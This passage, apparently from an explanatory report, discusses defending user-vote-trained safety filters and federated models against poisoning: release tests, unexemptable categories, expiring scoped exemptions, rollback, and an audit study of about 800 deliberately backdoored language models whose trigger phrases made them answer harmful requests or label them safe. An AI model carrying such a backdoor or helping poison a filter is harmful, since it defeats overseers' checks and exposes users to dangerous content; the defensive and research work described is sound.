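
The credentials kept out every false hospital but did not keep out real ones that cheated. When the two largest hospitals reversed their own outcomes, the average score fell to 0.41. Credentials and the median together kept it at 0.89, because the two dishonest hospitals were a minority of the ten. Tertulino and colleagues conclude that operators need both kinds of defence. Hospitals are an easy case for credentials because they are few and already licensed. A mail provider would instead face the problems of proof of personhood.

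### Tests before each release

None of these training methods rules out a successful attack, so an operator also has to check what it releases. NIST describes its 2025 taxonomy of attacks as voluntary guidance, so operators choose their own checks. Little published work seems to measure how well such checks stop poisoned exemptions, and the case for them rests mainly on past incidents and simple arithmetic.

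The most obvious check is a fixed collection of dangerous inputs that each new version must still block, like Gmail's "golden dataset". If poisoning makes the filter allow one in every 1,000 dangerous inputs, a random collection of 500 has a 61% chance of containing none of them. With 3,000, the chance falls to 5%. An operator that sorts dangers into categories can do better by including examples from each, though an attacker may still find dangerous inputs that the examples don't cover.

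If a new version of the filter allows any dangerous input that the old one blocked, someone should have to explain why before release. An operator that looks only at the total would dismiss one failure in 3,000, a change of 0.03%, as noise. This rule will delay some harmless updates, because retraining also changes a few verdicts by chance.

### Exemptions that votes can never grant

An operator can decide that no number of votes will exempt certain categories, such as help with biological weapons. Anthropic's vetted exemptions similarly never cover writing ransomware.

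If a filter stores what it learns in weights, votes on related subjects can weaken its refusals on a forbidden subject even after the operator deletes all votes on that subject, because models generalise. It is safer to add a second filter that never trains on users' votes and overrides the first on forbidden subjects. Its mistakes, however, last until the operator corrects them. If it wrongly blocked 1% of 10,000 harmless requests a day, the people who made those 100 requests would need another way to get help, such as individual vetting.

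### Scope, expiry and removal

An exemption with a narrow scope is less useful to an attacker. Ghitu and Wicker added a small set of weights to a large model and trained only those weights. An operator could keep a separate set for each customer, so one customer's votes would not affect any other customer. The operator could also delete a poisoned set without changing the others. But each set would be trained on votes from fewer people.

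Expiry dates limit how long an attacker can profit from an exemption. Suppose an exemption requires 200 votes at $12 each, which costs the attacker $2,400, and earns $100 a day. If it expires after 20 days, it earns $2,000 and the attack loses money, unless the attacker can use the same accounts to vote again. If votes also expire after 20 days, an item that attracts only two honest votes a day would never have more than 40 and so would never qualify. When a filter learns by retraining, its weights can't be given expiry dates, so the operator discards old votes and retrains from a version that never used them.

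To remove one group's influence, the operator must have recorded which account supplied each example. With a single model, it must retrain the whole model or return to an earlier version, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the whole GPT-4o update. Dividing the data by account and training a separate model on each group greatly reduces the retraining needed. If investigators find 50 false accounts, the operator needs to retrain at most 50 of 1,000 models.

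Federated learning makes a dishonest contributor's influence harder to remove, because each round of training builds on the one before. In Tertulino and colleagues' system, credentials expire and the authority can revoke them, and a permanent public record shows which hospital sent each update. Revocation stops a hospital's future updates but doesn't undo earlier ones. If a hospital had cheated since round 10 and the authority found out at round 50, the operator would have to return to the model from round 10 and repeat 40 rounds without that hospital. This would require saved copies of the model and the honest hospitals' cooperation.

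### Searching a finished model for poisoning

An auditor may have to examine a model without records of how it was trained. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested how well such audits work on about 800 language models that they had poisoned themselves. Each model had a backdoor triggered by a certain phrase, style or subject. A phrase made some of the models answer harmful requests, and made others, which were acting as safety filters, label harmful requests as safe.

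The auditor in the tests knew which behaviour to look for and could inspect the weights, but had no training data and no clean model for comparison. Three automated search methods never found the trigger phrase. They kept finding other inputs that made the model misbehave, but clean models have such inputs too.

A much simpler method worked better. The researchers inserted each of some 24,000 candidate phrases into about 150 test requests and ranked the phrases by how often they produced the bad behaviour. This identified the right phrase wherever the backdoor was effective. But the researchers had put that phrase among the candidates, and a real auditor wouldn't know what to include. Testing every combination of three words from a list of 24,000 would mean trying about 14 trillion phrases.

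Some poisoned models also became easier to manipulate in general, which an auditor can treat as a warning sign even without finding the trigger phrase. No method reliably found every backdoor.

An exemption won through ordinary votes may need no secret phrase, so an auditor can look for it with plain dangerous requests.
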